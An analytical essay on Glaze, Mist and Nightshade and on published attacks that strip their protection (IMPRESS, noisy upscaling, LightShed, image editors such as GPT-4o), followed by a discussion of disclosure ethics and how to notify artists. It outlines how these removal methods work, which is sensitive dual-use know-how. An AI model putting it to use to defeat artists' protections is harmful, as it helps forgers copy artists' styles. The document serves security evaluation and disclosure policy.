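The first serious challenge, IMPRESS, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in late 2023. It uses an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture into features and then rebuilds it. Rebuilding alters a picture protected with Glaze more than an ordinary one. IMPRESS searches for a further small change to the protected picture that removes this discrepancy, which is meant to restore the original features as well.

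In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the attackers' code and objected that the original tests had concentrated on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whom image generators can imitate without new pictures. When the Glaze team tried IMPRESS on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had many visible faults. IMPRESS also did badly on the smooth surfaces of two nineteenth-century painters, and it blurred unprotected pictures.

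Another objection was that the IMPRESS tests used CLIP to check only whether an imitation belonged to the right type of art. A very bad imitation of a cubist painting can pass this check because it is still cubist.

These objections are fair, but some of them also apply to the evidence for Glaze. The 2023 evaluation used the same kind of CLIP score alongside the artists' ratings, and the team says it stopped using the score with version 1.1 in October 2023. Nine of the 13 artists in the rated imitations were historical. The Glaze website now says that the tool has little or no effect when a generator already knows a style, such as Van Gogh's, although the 2023 evaluation reported 93.3% success for historical artists. The team's evidence against IMPRESS also consisted of sample images, with no count of how often the attack failed.

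### Noisy upscaling

A larger test followed in 2024. Hönig and colleagues tried Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on five historical and five contemporary artists. They protected 18 pictures by each artist, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and had it draw ten subjects, including a piano and a castle in the jungle. They did this once without trying to remove the protection, and once with each of four methods:

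- *Gaussian noising* adds faint random noise to the protected pictures.
- *DiffPure* adds noise and uses another image generator to remove it.
- *Noisy upscaling* adds noise and then enlarges the picture with a program trained on noisy images.
- *IMPRESS++* is an extended version of IMPRESS, which also steers the generator away from the look of protected pictures and cleans the finished imitations.

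Five people then compared each imitation with one from a generator trained on the artist's unprotected pictures, judging once for quality and once for style. They should choose the imitation based on protected pictures 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. The table shows the average results, with quality first and style second.

| Method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
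|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt at removal | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% | 11.6% / 21.8% |
| Gaussian noising | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% | 20.6% / 31.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% | 32.2% / 28.6% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% | 26.6% / 31.0% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 45.0% / 44.0% |
| Best of the four for each subject | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

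Noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to an image before upscaling it, worked best. Hönig and colleagues report a median success rate above 40% against every tool. The method differs only slightly from a test that Glaze had already passed, in which the Glaze team compressed images before upscaling them. The upscaler made the compression faults more obvious, but it removed random noise much better because it had been trained on noisy images.

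The last row of the table slightly overstates how well removal works. It compares the imitation that people liked best out of four attempts with a single attempt from unprotected pictures. Some of the four will do well by luck, so this figure can exceed 50% even if every method leaves some protection. The row is still relevant to artists because a forger can also choose the best of several attempts.

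Even when nobody tried to remove it, Glaze was also weaker than its makers had reported. Hönig and colleagues say that people preferred 30% of the imitations from Glaze-protected pictures to imitations from unprotected ones. That matches the result for style, but the average for quality was 22%. They calculate that the 2023 evaluation implied at most 10%. An imitation from protected pictures could win a comparison only if it succeeded or the other one failed, and in that evaluation imitations succeeded 6% of the time with Glaze and failed 4% of the time without it. The conversion is rough because the two studies asked people different questions.

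Part of the gap probably came from how the original test produced its imitations. The Glaze team shared its training program, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper had reported version 2.1. When Hönig and colleagues ran this program on unprotected art, the imitations were much worse than those from their own standard program. The 2023 scores therefore measured protection against a fairly weak imitation method. Many tests of image-classifier defences had a similar problem, using attacks that were too weak.

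The new results countered the Glaze team's main objection to IMPRESS, since noisy upscaling worked as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). They give less support to IMPRESS as a method. Against Glaze, IMPRESS++ improved the quality of imitations but scored slightly lower on style than leaving the protection in place. Hönig and colleagues call the main idea of IMPRESS sound, which seems generous given these figures.

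### Who judged the imitations

The judges were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Hönig and colleagues say that most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. A few agreed that the removal methods worked on their art, but too few for a reliable count.

A careless judge chooses at random, which also gives 50%, so bad judging makes the protection look more thoroughly broken. In a pilot study the answers were barely better than chance, and Hönig and colleagues added checks to screen out poor judges.

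The main results suggest that the checks worked. With Mist and no removal, judges preferred the imitation from protected pictures only 9% of the time for quality. Random votes would pick that imitation half the time, so at most 18% of votes can have been random. Excluding that many random votes would lower the result for noisy upscaling on Mist only from 42.8% to about 41%.

Careful judges may still miss faults that an artist would notice. The Glaze team had already made this point about paid workers. Hönig and colleagues reply that these workers resemble the people who buy digital art, and an artist can lose work if ordinary customers accept an imitation. Which judges are better depends on the harm. An illustrator who sells cheap portraits online should worry about ordinary customers, while a concept artist whose clients are art directors may have more protection than these votes suggest.

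A score of 50% can also mean that both imitations are bad. Hönig and colleagues looked at pairs in which all five judges preferred the imitation from unprotected art, and in many of them neither imitation had captured the style. Some artists are hard to imitate. For one contemporary artist in the study, noisy upscaling of Glaze-protected pictures scored 12% on quality and 30% on style, while for another it scored 54% and 58%. Each of these figures comes from only 50 votes. The second artist had scored 56% on style with no attempt at removal, so Glaze apparently did not protect that artist's style in this test. Neither artist could have known beforehand how well Glaze would work, because the tools offer no way to check.

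### What the Glaze team said about the attack

Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to the makers of the tools before publishing. The Glaze team thanked them and confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team argued that the method also damages the picture, because the added noise forces the upscaler to guess what many small areas should look like, which removes some of the artist's work along with the protection. It expected the most damage in faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures, and less in flat colours, which are easier to guess.

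The votes only weakly support this. With Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 26% on quality for Albrecht Dürer, whose pictures are finely detailed, and 56% for Edward Hopper, whose surfaces are smoother. But if lost detail were the main reason, Dürer should have scored lower than Hopper with the other tools too. Both painters scored 38% with Mist, and Dürer scored higher than Hopper with Anti-DreamBooth. Two painters are too few to decide the matter.

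The team also underestimated the attack in its first tests, which used its own version of noisy upscaling. When Hönig and colleagues shared their code, it produced better pictures. The team added the new results to its reply and said so.

### Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2

Glaze has changed several times since 2023, but only one update was a direct response to noisy upscaling.

| Version | What the makers say about it | Published evidence on removal |
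|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (March 2023) | First release | The makers' own survey of artists |
| 1.1 (October 2023) | Update | Hönig and colleagues' study of ten artists |
| 2.0 (by mid-2024) | Stronger against newer generators, especially for cartoons and other smooth art | Hönig and colleagues' sample images for one artist |
| 2.1 (2024) | Bug fixes and changes to resist noisy upscaling | The makers' sample images |
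| 2.2 (current in autumn 2026) | Windows release that supports newer graphics cards | No independent test known |

Glaze 2.0 came out after Hönig and colleagues had finished collecting votes. They tested it on pictures by Stas Voloshin, a contemporary cartoon-style artist, and found that noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation. They chose a cartoonist because Glaze's makers had promised the greatest improvement for such art. But the Glaze team also says that smooth art like this is the easiest to strip of its protection. The test is therefore good evidence that 2.0 failed for this kind of picture, but it doesn't show much about how 2.0 performs on heavily textured oil paintings. Mist also released a second version, which failed a similar test on the same artist's work.

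For version 2.1, the Glaze team published before-and-after examples of three kinds of art: detailed photographs, highly textured art and art with smooth colours. The team concluded that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, but that the attack's effect still varies a lot, with cartoons and anime among the most vulnerable. The team's reply includes no success rates or ratings by artists. In it, they describe the changes as "short term tweaks" to version 2.0 and promise a stronger update later.

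Hönig and colleagues say that Glaze 2.1 protects against their specific attacks. This is a stronger claim than the Glaze team's own, which includes qualifications about particular styles. Hönig and colleagues report no test of 2.1, so their statement is not independent confirmation. They add that a new attack could adapt to the update.

Other researchers do not seem to have settled the question. *GLEAN* (2024), which proposes another way to remove Glaze, refers to the "claimed greater resistance" of Glaze 2.1. No outside group appears to have repeated the noisy upscaling study on version 2.1 or 2.2 with a proper count of successes.

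The repair has stopped the original attack only in its makers' examples, and perhaps only for some kinds of art. Stopping that attack is the easiest test of restoration. There is no published evidence that the repair stops variants of the attack or an attacker who has studied the repair. If other people have already saved a picture protected with an older version, the repair cannot help it.

The stronger update had not appeared on the Glaze website by autumn 2026. Version 2.2 was still the latest, and its announcement mentions only the new graphics cards. The developers may have made other changes without announcing them, since the program's code isn't public.

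### LightShed

In August 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented *LightShed*, a new kind of attack on Glaze, at the USENIX Security conference, where the Glaze team had presented its tool two years earlier. Noisy upscaling works without any knowledge of the tool that protected a picture. *LightShed* instead uses a program trained to recognise what the protection tools add, based on many examples made with those tools.

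LightShed also targets Nightshade, a second tool from the Glaze team. Nightshade is meant to damage any generator that trains on a protected picture, by changing the picture so that its features no longer match its caption. For example, a picture of a dog might have features closer to those of a cat, and a generator trained on enough such pictures would start to confuse the two.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models (2025)* explains how the attack works:

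1. The attacker trains an autoencoder to ignore what a picture shows and to output only its protective perturbation.
2. For a new picture, the program measures the entropy of this output, which is a measure of how varied its values are. A blank output has an entropy of zero.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program reports that the picture is protected.
4. It subtracts the estimated perturbation from the picture.

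The cleaned picture is *x*clean = *x* − δ̂, where *x* is the protected picture and δ̂ is the program's estimate of the change Glaze made. If Glaze brightened a pixel by 0.030 and the program estimated 0.028, subtracting the estimate would leave a change of 0.002.

LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the unprotected ones. These figures measure detection, not removal, and do not apply to Glaze. Foerster and colleagues report in their summary that the method also works against Glaze, but they give no figure and do not say which version they used. *University of Cambridge's AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) states that the tools cannot reliably stop models from training on artists' work. That conclusion is reasonable given all the attacks together, but the detection rate alone would not prove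 it.

Detection might even satisfy artists who object to training, because a company that collects pictures in bulk could use it to leave out every picture protected with Nightshade. These artists lose only if the company removes the protection and trains on the result.

Accurate detection would be more harmful for Glaze. In 2023 the tool did well with only a quarter of an artist's pictures protected because the forger trained on all of them. The best detector available then was poor. If LightShed recognises Glaze nearly as well as it recognises Nightshade, a forger could train on only the unprotected pictures and would not need to remove the protection from the rest.

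The attack also weakens the case for keeping Glaze's code secret. The Glaze team says it withholds the code to make adaptive attacks harder, and that an attacker would need to know exactly which hidden feature Glaze had changed in each picture. But anyone can run the program and collect its output. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* infers from LightShed's success that the changes follow regular patterns, which a program can learn from examples.

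A repair would have to make these patterns much less regular. If a new version of Glaze only used a different pattern, an attacker could run it on new pictures and retrain LightShed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had encountered the same problem with facial recognition and suggested giving each user a secret random element.

The makers of Glaze do not appear to have announced such a repair. In July 2026, the Glaze website still listed only two known attacks, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, and did not mention LightShed. The same page said that adding noise to a picture doesn't break Glaze. This may be true of noise alone, but it is misleading to artists because the best-known attack begins by adding noise.

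The attackers say they want to "co-evolve defenses" with artists and other scientists. The LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who request it. This may delay a forger who wants to use LightShed, but noisy upscaling is already public.

### Ordinary image editors

LightShed may not work equally well on every tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested it on cat photos protected with Mist, using the version that LightShed's makers had trained for Mist. They then trained an image generator on the cleaned photos. In more than 85% of comparisons, people preferred cat images from a generator trained on unprotected photos, so LightShed had not restored the photos' usefulness. One author had also worked on LightShed, which makes this negative result more credible.

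Pleimling and colleagues' own method is to ask a general image editor, in plain words, to clean up the picture. When they used OpenAI's GPT-4o on the protected photos, people said in more than 80% of comparisons that the resulting cats matched the description better than cats from unprotected photos.

However, the study found no significant difference between cats from unprotected photos and cats from uncleaned Mist-protected photos. The first round had only 15 participants and 100 pairs of images, shared among five conditions, so it could easily have missed a difference. But if Mist had little effect in this setting, the experiment cannot show how well the editor removed its protection, and may mainly show that GPT-4o makes cat photos look better.

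A test on Van Gogh's paintings gives clearer evidence about Mist. CLIP placed Van Gogh among its three most likely answers for 1.3% of imitations made from protected pictures. This rose to 48.2% after the pictures were treated with INSIGHT, a method designed to remove such protection, and to 74.6% with FLUX, a general image editor that anyone can download. The Glaze team's objections to IMPRESS apply here too, because generators can already imitate Van Gogh's style and CLIP may not detect poor image quality. The test also used only 19 paintings.

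Glaze was not among the six protections in the study, so its resistance to these editors is unknown. Pleimling and colleagues rebuilt UnGANable, which protects faces, to account for one of the editors when computing its changes. The same editor still removed the protection from about 14 of 17 pictures. A similar change to SIREN, which marks pictures so that artists can trace their use in training, did not help. The tools' makers might do better than the attackers did in these attempts, but adding a known attack to the design does not seem to be enough alone.

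### The comparison with antivirus software

The Glaze team doesn't claim that its tool is permanent. In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, it compares Glaze with antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although none can promise to stop future attacks. The team says artists face harm every day and understand that protection is a continuing fight. When an attack appears, the team will improve Glaze, and artists will update the program and protect their pictures again. The team gives the same answer to Hönig and colleagues' charge that weak protection may leave artists worse off.

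The comparison with spam filters works for the program itself. The desktop version regularly checks for updates, and the team can update WebGlaze, which runs on its servers, for everyone at once. Artists can therefore give new pictures the newest protection, just as new email passes through the newest filter.

Updating a broken defence works much less well for pictures that are already public. When a spammer finds a trick that gets past a filter, the provider can block it, and the spammer then needs a new trick for the next message. A forger who has saved an artist's pictures can keep attacking those copies after Glaze is updated, and needs to succeed only once.

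Antivirus software cannot undo every failure either. If a virus copies somebody's private files, no later update can make them private again. But the virus harms only the people it reached before the update. When somebody breaks a version of Glaze, every saved picture protected by that version becomes vulnerable, including those that nobody had attacked.

A closer comparison is an encrypted message that an eavesdropper records and can read if anyone later breaks the cipher. People choosing a cipher therefore have to consider how long a message must stay secret. Artists who use Glaze likewise have to consider how long their work needs protection, but Glaze lacks a cipher's long record of surviving attacks.

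The Glaze team suggests protecting old pictures again, but Hönig and colleagues point out that the earlier versions may survive in internet archives. The team had recognised a similar limit in 2023, when it wrote that forgers could imitate established artists from work published before Glaze existed.

In the 2023 survey, more than 40% of artists with work online expected to add over a quarter of their current total each year. If an artist added exactly a quarter of that total each year, a new version of Glaze would protect 20% of the collection after one year and half of it after four. This would help only if the forger could not pick out the older pictures.

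The comparison with a spam filter fits some artists better than others. More than 81% of those surveyed said their style had changed during their career, and half of these were less concerned about theft of their old styles. They may care most about new work, which an updated tool might protect. An artist who has drawn the same well-known character for twenty years gains much less from an update.

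## What non-expert users can learn and do after a break

Artists can protect their pictures again, or stop posting them, only if they learn that the old protection has failed. The researchers who broke the defence usually tell its developer first, and users find out last. People who use a hosted language model rarely need to know, because the provider can repair a filter without their help. Phone owners have to install an update, which may arrive months after the flaw became public. Artists have more to do, because no update can change the pictures they have already posted.

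### When to make a break public

In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) argues that researchers should decide when to announce a flaw based mainly on how easily the developer can fix it. He places flaws on a spectrum from patchable to unpatchable.

His example of a patchable flaw is a bug in a web server. The developer corrects the server, every user gets the repair without installing anything, and the bug can't hurt anyone afterwards. Researchers should therefore give the developer time to fix it before they go public.

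Carlini imagines a break in AES or RSA, two of the most widely used encryption methods. Developers could switch to a new method, but anyone who had saved copies of files encrypted with the old one could now read them. Carlini concludes that researchers should publish such a break at once, perhaps after warning the most important targets. The longer they wait, the more data people will encrypt with the broken method.

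He describes how he has handled flaws of both kinds:

| Flaw | What the developer could do | What Carlini did |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in websites | Repair the site for everyone | Reported them, and usually published nothing |
| A way to extract training data from ChatGPT | Change the service | Gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing |
| Expired web addresses in lists of training images, which an attacker could buy | Add a check that the images haven't changed | Published after the owners of the lists had added it |
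| Breaks in encryption schemes for private datasets | Nothing for data already released | Published as soon as possible |
| The attack on Glaze | Nothing for pictures that people have already saved | Sent the makers a draft to check for errors, but did not wait for a patch |

One of Carlini's older cases fits the spectrum less neatly. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that let him change other students' records if they visited a web page he controlled. The bugs were of a kind that can normally be patched, but everyone who had built the system had left, and he didn't disclose the flaw publicly for four years. Students had to use the system whether or not they knew about the flaw, so disclosing it would have helped only attackers.

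This suggests that researchers should also ask whether users can act on the news that a defence has been broken. Artists can stop posting their work or post less of it, which strengthens Carlini's case for publishing the attack on Glaze quickly.

His argument is weaker for pictures that are already online. He writes that when a flaw can't be patched, basically all the possible damage has already happened. But a forger who has saved a protected picture may not know how to remove the protection until somebody publishes a method. Publication can therefore cause some harm to old pictures while preventing harm to new ones.

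Suppose an artist has 150 protected pictures online and adds two a week. If researchers wait twelve weeks for a patch before publishing the attack, the artist posts 24 more pictures with the broken protection, but forgers who depend on the published method start work on the first 150 twelve weeks later. That is a bad trade for an illustrator whose style hardly changes, because the patch will never protect those 150 pictures. It might suit a news photographer, whose pictures lose most of their value within weeks.

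Carlini has a stake in this case because he helped write the attack on Glaze and his post answers criticism from Ben Zhao, whose research group makes the tool. But his argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and he applied the same rule to encryption schemes unrelated to Zhao.

### Why researchers usually warn the developer first

A private warning lets the developer check the attack for mistakes and prepare a repair, so that users get the patch when they learn of the attack. The Glaze team benefited from such a warning even though the attackers, Hönig and colleagues, had not agreed to wait. In its reply, the team thanked them for the early notice and announced version 2.1 for later the same day, with WebGlaze, the online version, to follow within the week.

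Keeping a flaw secret for a long time is risky because someone else may find it. Carlini told OpenAI about a way to steal part of a language model, and OpenAI repaired its service before he published. Another group had discovered the attack independently and announced it a week after he did.

Some developers also don't answer. *GLEAN* reports that several attempts to contact the Glaze team about a new removal method went unanswered, and states that its code will stay private until the team responds. This lets the developer block the code's release by not replying. A fixed deadline, like the 90 days for ChatGPT, avoids the problem.

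In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that software disclosure practices had developed over 40 years and had often shortened the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. It also warned that flaws in machine learning often differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. With Glaze, for example, the usual delay in publishing a flaw until users have a patch makes little sense, because the patch can't protect the files at risk.

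Academic conferences have since asked researchers to consider more carefully whom their work might harm. USENIX (2024) introduced new ethics guidelines in its call for papers for the 2025 USENIX Security conference and gave authors an extra page to discuss them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) offers worked examples for meeting such requirements. It warns that researchers may help attackers by publishing tools, methods or vulnerabilities, and shows how to identify the people a project might harm.

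An attack on Glaze would affect users such as artists who have already posted protected pictures. They usually take no part in the private discussions between the researchers and the developer. The developer may want more time to finish a patch, but an artist who is about to post a new portfolio would rather know about the attack immediately.

### How much of the attack to publish

An early announcement doesn't have to include a working attack. The LightShed team published its method but gives its code only to researchers who ask for it. The online record *Lightshed Artifact* (2025) has been public since January 2025, but only people with permission can open its files.

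This arrangement seems to fit USENIX's rule for the 2025 conference, which required researchers to make their results available or explain why they couldn't. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* for 2026 is stricter and requires authors to share code and data publicly and permanently or risk immediate rejection. Unless the conference allows exceptions, a team with a similar attack would have to release it in full or publish elsewhere.

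Restricting access to LightShed's code probably slows some forgers down, because they would have to collect many protected pictures and train their own version. Pleimling and colleagues were still able to test LightShed independently on pictures protected with Mist. But artists can't easily find out whether LightShed can recognise their own pictures.

Before submitting their paper, Pleimling and colleagues told the makers of all six protection schemes they had found vulnerable. They then made their code and data public, having decided that this posed no safety concern. Keeping the code private would have achieved little, because anyone who has read a description of the attack can repeat it by asking an existing image editor to clean up a picture.

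Withholding code therefore makes most sense when an attack is hard to rebuild from its description. Attacks on language models are often the easiest to copy, because the whole attack may be text. In the game Tensor Trust, when an attack broke a player's defence, that player used the same attack on someone else within a week in 10% of cases.

Chen and colleagues suggest telling the owner of a broken defence which technique the attacker used and which instruction it defeated, without showing the full text of the attack. Alternatively, the owner could receive the text after changing the defence. Chen and colleagues present both ideas as hypotheses for others to test. People may still learn the technique from a summary, and an owner who can't see the attack may take longer to repair the defence.

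The second idea would not work for published pictures, because the repair would never reach copies that forgers have already saved. Chen and colleagues also propose something more useful here, tools that let owners run an attack against a repaired defence without getting a copy of the attack. The maker of a protection tool could similarly offer a service that tries the known removal methods on an artist's picture and returns only a score. The artist would learn something about that picture, and a forger who used the service would not get a cleaned copy.

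### What artists know and use

Many artists have tried protection tools. LightShed reports that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times by 2025. One person may download a program several times, so the number of users is probably much lower.

The survey in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) gives a better idea of what individual artists do. It covered 203 artists who share work online, two thirds of them professionals. Of these, 169 (83%) had taken action because of AI-generated art, and 71% of those who had acted used Glaze, which is about 120 people, or 59% of the whole sample. Other common measures were posting less and posting smaller versions of pictures.

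The 59% is probably too high for artists in general. The researchers recruited people through artists' professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on, and members of such networks are more likely to have heard of Glaze. The survey shows that many artists use the tool, but it didn't ask which version they used or whether they had protected their old pictures again after an update, so it doesn't show whether they keep their protection current.

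The same survey covered robots.txt, a file in which website owners can ask automated programs not to collect their pages. This is a much simpler measure than Glaze, but 59% of the artists had never heard of it. On a five-point scale, their average familiarity was 4.60 for "website", 1.99 for "robots.txt" and 1.56 for "nearest diffusion tree", a term the researchers had made up to catch careless answers.

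Of the 119 artists who had never heard of robots.txt, 113 understood its basic purpose after reading a short description, which is encouraging for anyone who has to explain a break to artists. Another 38 artists had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, but 27 of them had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

The researchers also checked 1,182 artists' websites. Three of the hosting companies show how much depends on what the artist has to do:

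| Hosting company | What the artist has to do | Sites that ask AI crawlers to stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonmade | Nothing, because the company's standard file includes the request | 100% |
| Squarespace | Switch on an option | 17% |
| Wix (paid version) | Edit the file | 0% |

These companies have different customers, and Carbonmade hosted only 1.5% of the sites. The percentages also count requests to crawlers rather than security updates, so they don't predict how many people will install an update. But the large differences suggest that a repair will reach far more people if the developer can apply it for them. The Glaze team can do this for new pictures by updating WebGlaze, but artists have to replace their old pictures themselves.

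### Checking and re-protecting old pictures

Artists who hear about a break will want to know whether their own pictures are still safe, but they cannot tell by looking. To test the protection, an artist would have to try to remove it as a forger would, train an image generator on the results, and compare its imitations with those of a generator trained on unprotected pictures. If the imitations are equally good, the protection has failed, but if they are worse, a more skilled forger might still succeed.

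Artists also can't judge their own case from published averages, because Hönig and colleagues found large differences between artists. They get no warning of an attack, since a forger can work on a saved copy in private. An imitation that appears online isn't proof that the protection was broken, because the forger may have trained only on unprotected pictures.

After a break, it is safest to assume that every picture protected with the affected version is vulnerable. The Glaze team expects artists to update the program and "re-glaze their images as needed", but doesn't estimate the work involved. Shan and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that artists with many pictures online could protect and upload them again, but admitted that this isn't always possible.

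Suppose an artist has 200 pictures, each posted on three websites. If the program needs ten minutes per picture, it will run for about 33 hours, though the artist can do something else meanwhile. If replacing each copy takes three minutes, the 600 copies will take 30 hours of the artist's own time, and the artist would have to spend those hours again after the next break. These figures are invented, and a faster computer or a smaller portfolio would reduce the total time.

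The artist also needs the unprotected originals, and some websites may not let the artist replace a picture without losing its comments or address. The artist may be unable to replace pictures on a client's website.

Re-protecting old pictures helps only against forgers who haven't saved the earlier copies. It therefore makes sense for artists to protect new work first and then, on websites they control, replace the pictures that best show their current style. Deleting an old picture is faster than replacing it and protects it at least as well against anyone who collects pictures later, so only the pictures artists still want people to see are worth re-protecting.

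### Whether weak protection is worse than none

Hönig and colleagues write that the tools they tested give artists a "false sense of security". The Glaze team takes their message to be that imperfect protection is worse than none, and disagrees. As with Fawkes, whether it is worse depends on what people would do without the tool.

Suppose an artist gains 30 points from posting a portfolio and loses 100 if someone mimics their work. Without protection, someone is certain to do so. The artist believes a tool prevents mimicry 90% of the time, but it works only 20% of the time. The artist therefore expects to lose 10 points to mimicry on average, which is less than the 30 gained by posting, but the true expected loss is 80.

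One artist would post only with protection. Another would post in any case, perhaps because they haven't thought about mimicry. The table shows the value of posting minus the expected loss:

| | Posts only because of the tool | Would post anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 0 (does not post) | 30 − 100 = −70 |
| With the tool, as the artist imagines it | 30 − 10 = +20 | 30 − 10 = +20 |
| With the tool, in reality | 30 − 80 = −50 | 30 − 80 = −50 |
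| Real effect of the tool | 50 points worse | 20 points better |

The same tool harms one artist and helps the other. With these numbers, it does more harm than good if more than about 29% of its users would not have posted without it.

The harm comes from the mistaken belief, not the tool's weakness. If the first artist knew that the tool worked only 20% of the time, they would not post and would lose nothing. The second artist would still gain 20 points. Posting would be worthwhile for the first artist only if the tool worked at least 70% of the time.

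The result also depends on how likely mimicry is. If there were only a 20% chance that anybody would try to imitate the artist, posting without protection would be worth 30 − 20 = 10 points, and the tool would reduce the expected loss from 20 to 16. Both artists would then have good reason to post anyway, so false confidence matters most to people who have serious doubts about posting.

Many artists have such doubts. Shan and colleagues received 1,207 responses to a survey, almost all from artists. More than 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those had already reduced or removed it because of AI mimicry, or expected to. The 53% is well above the 29% in the example, but the two figures measure different things, since an artist who plans to post less will not necessarily post more after installing Glaze.

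Evidence about what artists actually posted is less clear. Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024), in *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice*, counted uploads to two popular websites for artists, ArtStation and DeviantArt, from January 2021 to October 2023 by 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers each. Uploads fell on ArtStation but rose on DeviantArt. On DeviantArt, artists who had posted before January 2022 posted less over time, while those who started later posted more.

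The researchers suspect that seniors were reacting to AI and to the earlier boom in digital art tokens, but acknowledge that they haven't ruled out other causes. Their method would also produce part of this pattern by itself. Juniors start from zero uploads in January 2022 by definition, so their numbers can only rise at first, while each year some seniors would stop posting even without AI. The study doesn't record who used Glaze, which came out only seven months before the data end.

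Neither study reports whether a protection tool led artists to post work they would otherwise have kept private. To find out, researchers could compare how much artists posted before and after they began using Glaze, and ask the artists what they would have posted without it.

Some evidence suggests that artists can use a tool without trusting it too much. In the survey for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 77% of the artists who had not heard of robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it, yet 47% of all the artists surveyed already used it or were interested in doing so. This supports the Glaze team's view that artists accept imperfect protection. But the team had reported success rates above 90% in 2023, so an artist who relied on those figures could easily have been as overconfident as the artist in the example.

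### What a notice to users should contain

A useful notice would tell artists which versions are affected, which files stay vulnerable after the update, and what else they can do. The Glaze website covers part of this in a short entry on noisy upscaling. It says that this attack had significant results on version 1.1 and that version 2.1 resists it better.

The entry does not mention version 2.0, the greater risk to cartoons and other smooth art, or that pictures published with an old version stay vulnerable. An artist would need these details to decide what to do next.

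Developers may be slow to advertise a failure, so researchers should also publish a summary that artists can understand. Hanna Foerster, LightShed's first author, makes this point in a University of Cambridge announcement: "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk". The developer can reach current users more easily than researchers can, for instance by showing a notice when the program checks for updates. People who have deleted the program will miss the notice, even though their old pictures are still online.

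The notice should describe the limits of the alternatives too, or artists may simply move their false confidence to another measure:

| Alternative | How it helps | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Posting fewer or smaller pictures | Gives a forger less to learn from | Clients see less as well |
| Asking crawlers to stay away with robots.txt | Keeps out companies that respect the request | It can't stop a person, or a crawler that ignores it |
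| Using a website that blocks automated visitors | Stops some crawlers that ignore requests | A forger can still save pictures by hand |
| Deleting old pictures | Keeps them from people who start looking later | It can't delete saved copies |
| Relying on an image generator to refuse | OpenAI, for example, blocks some requests for living artists' styles | A forger can use a generator without such a block |

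Reducing their online presence can harm artists' careers, and 55% of the artists whom Shan and colleagues asked about this expected a significant effect. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found in tests that all but one of the major crawlers that collect training data respected robots.txt requests, but most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not.

A notice for an imaginary tool might read:

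> Researchers have found a way to remove the protection that versions 1.0 to 1.4 add to pictures. Version 1.5 stopped their method on 46 of 50 test pictures, but nobody has yet tested it against an attacker who knows how the new version works. If you have posted pictures protected with an older version, it is safest to assume that anyone who saved them can now copy your style. Updating the program does not change those pictures. You can protect the originals again and replace the copies you control, but this will not help against people who have already saved the old ones. This update is not a good reason to post a picture you would not post unprotected.
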